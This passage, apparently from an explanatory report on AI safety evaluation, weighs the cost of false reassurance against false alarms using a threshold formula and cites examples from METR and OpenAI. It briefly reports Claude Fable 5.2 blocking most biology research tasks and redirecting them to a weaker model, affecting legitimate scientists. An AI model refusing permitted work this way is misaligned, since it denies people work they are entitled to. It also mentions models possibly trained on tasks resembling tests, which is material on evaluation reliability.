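Researchers would have to repeat at least part of the study for new models, and after compression or further training of existing ones. New models may have different weaknesses, and developers may have trained them on tasks that resemble the test. METR suspected this had happened when Mythos 5.1 did very well on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model. METR still found the model below expert level on tasks that needed more judgement.

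### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence a developer should demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let R be the expected harm from false reassurance, meaning the release of a dangerous model without extra safeguards. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards that a harmless model did not need. If the safeguards would prevent the harm and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, they are worth applying when

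p > F / (R + F).

Suppose R is $10 billion and F is $100 million. The developer should then apply safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 percent. A component test that leaves a 10 percent chance of danger, about ten times that threshold, doesn't justify going without safeguards.

The same figures can be used to work out when an end-to-end test is worth its price. At a 10 percent chance of danger, safeguards would be unnecessary nine times in ten, wasting an average of $90 million, so a perfect test would be worth up to that much. If a cheap component test had lowered the estimated chance to 0.01 percent, the expected harm without safeguards would be $1 million, and a $2 million trial would cost more than it could save. Real trials are worth less than perfect ones because their results can be ambiguous.

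These amounts are invented, but severe harm could be much larger. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. False alarms are a problem too. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and redirects them to a weaker model, which affects many legitimate scientists.

OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence when it restricted work with Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its work because of both these early results and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging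 Face. The further tests described in September confirmed the concern. If they had not, the company would have lost some time, but waiting for certainty would have left a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls.

A long laboratory trial usually ends too late to determine whether the model it tested should be released, but it can still show whether quicker tests are reliable. In 2025, OpenAI proposed running tests that can keep up with frequent releases and validating them with "periodic deeper dives."
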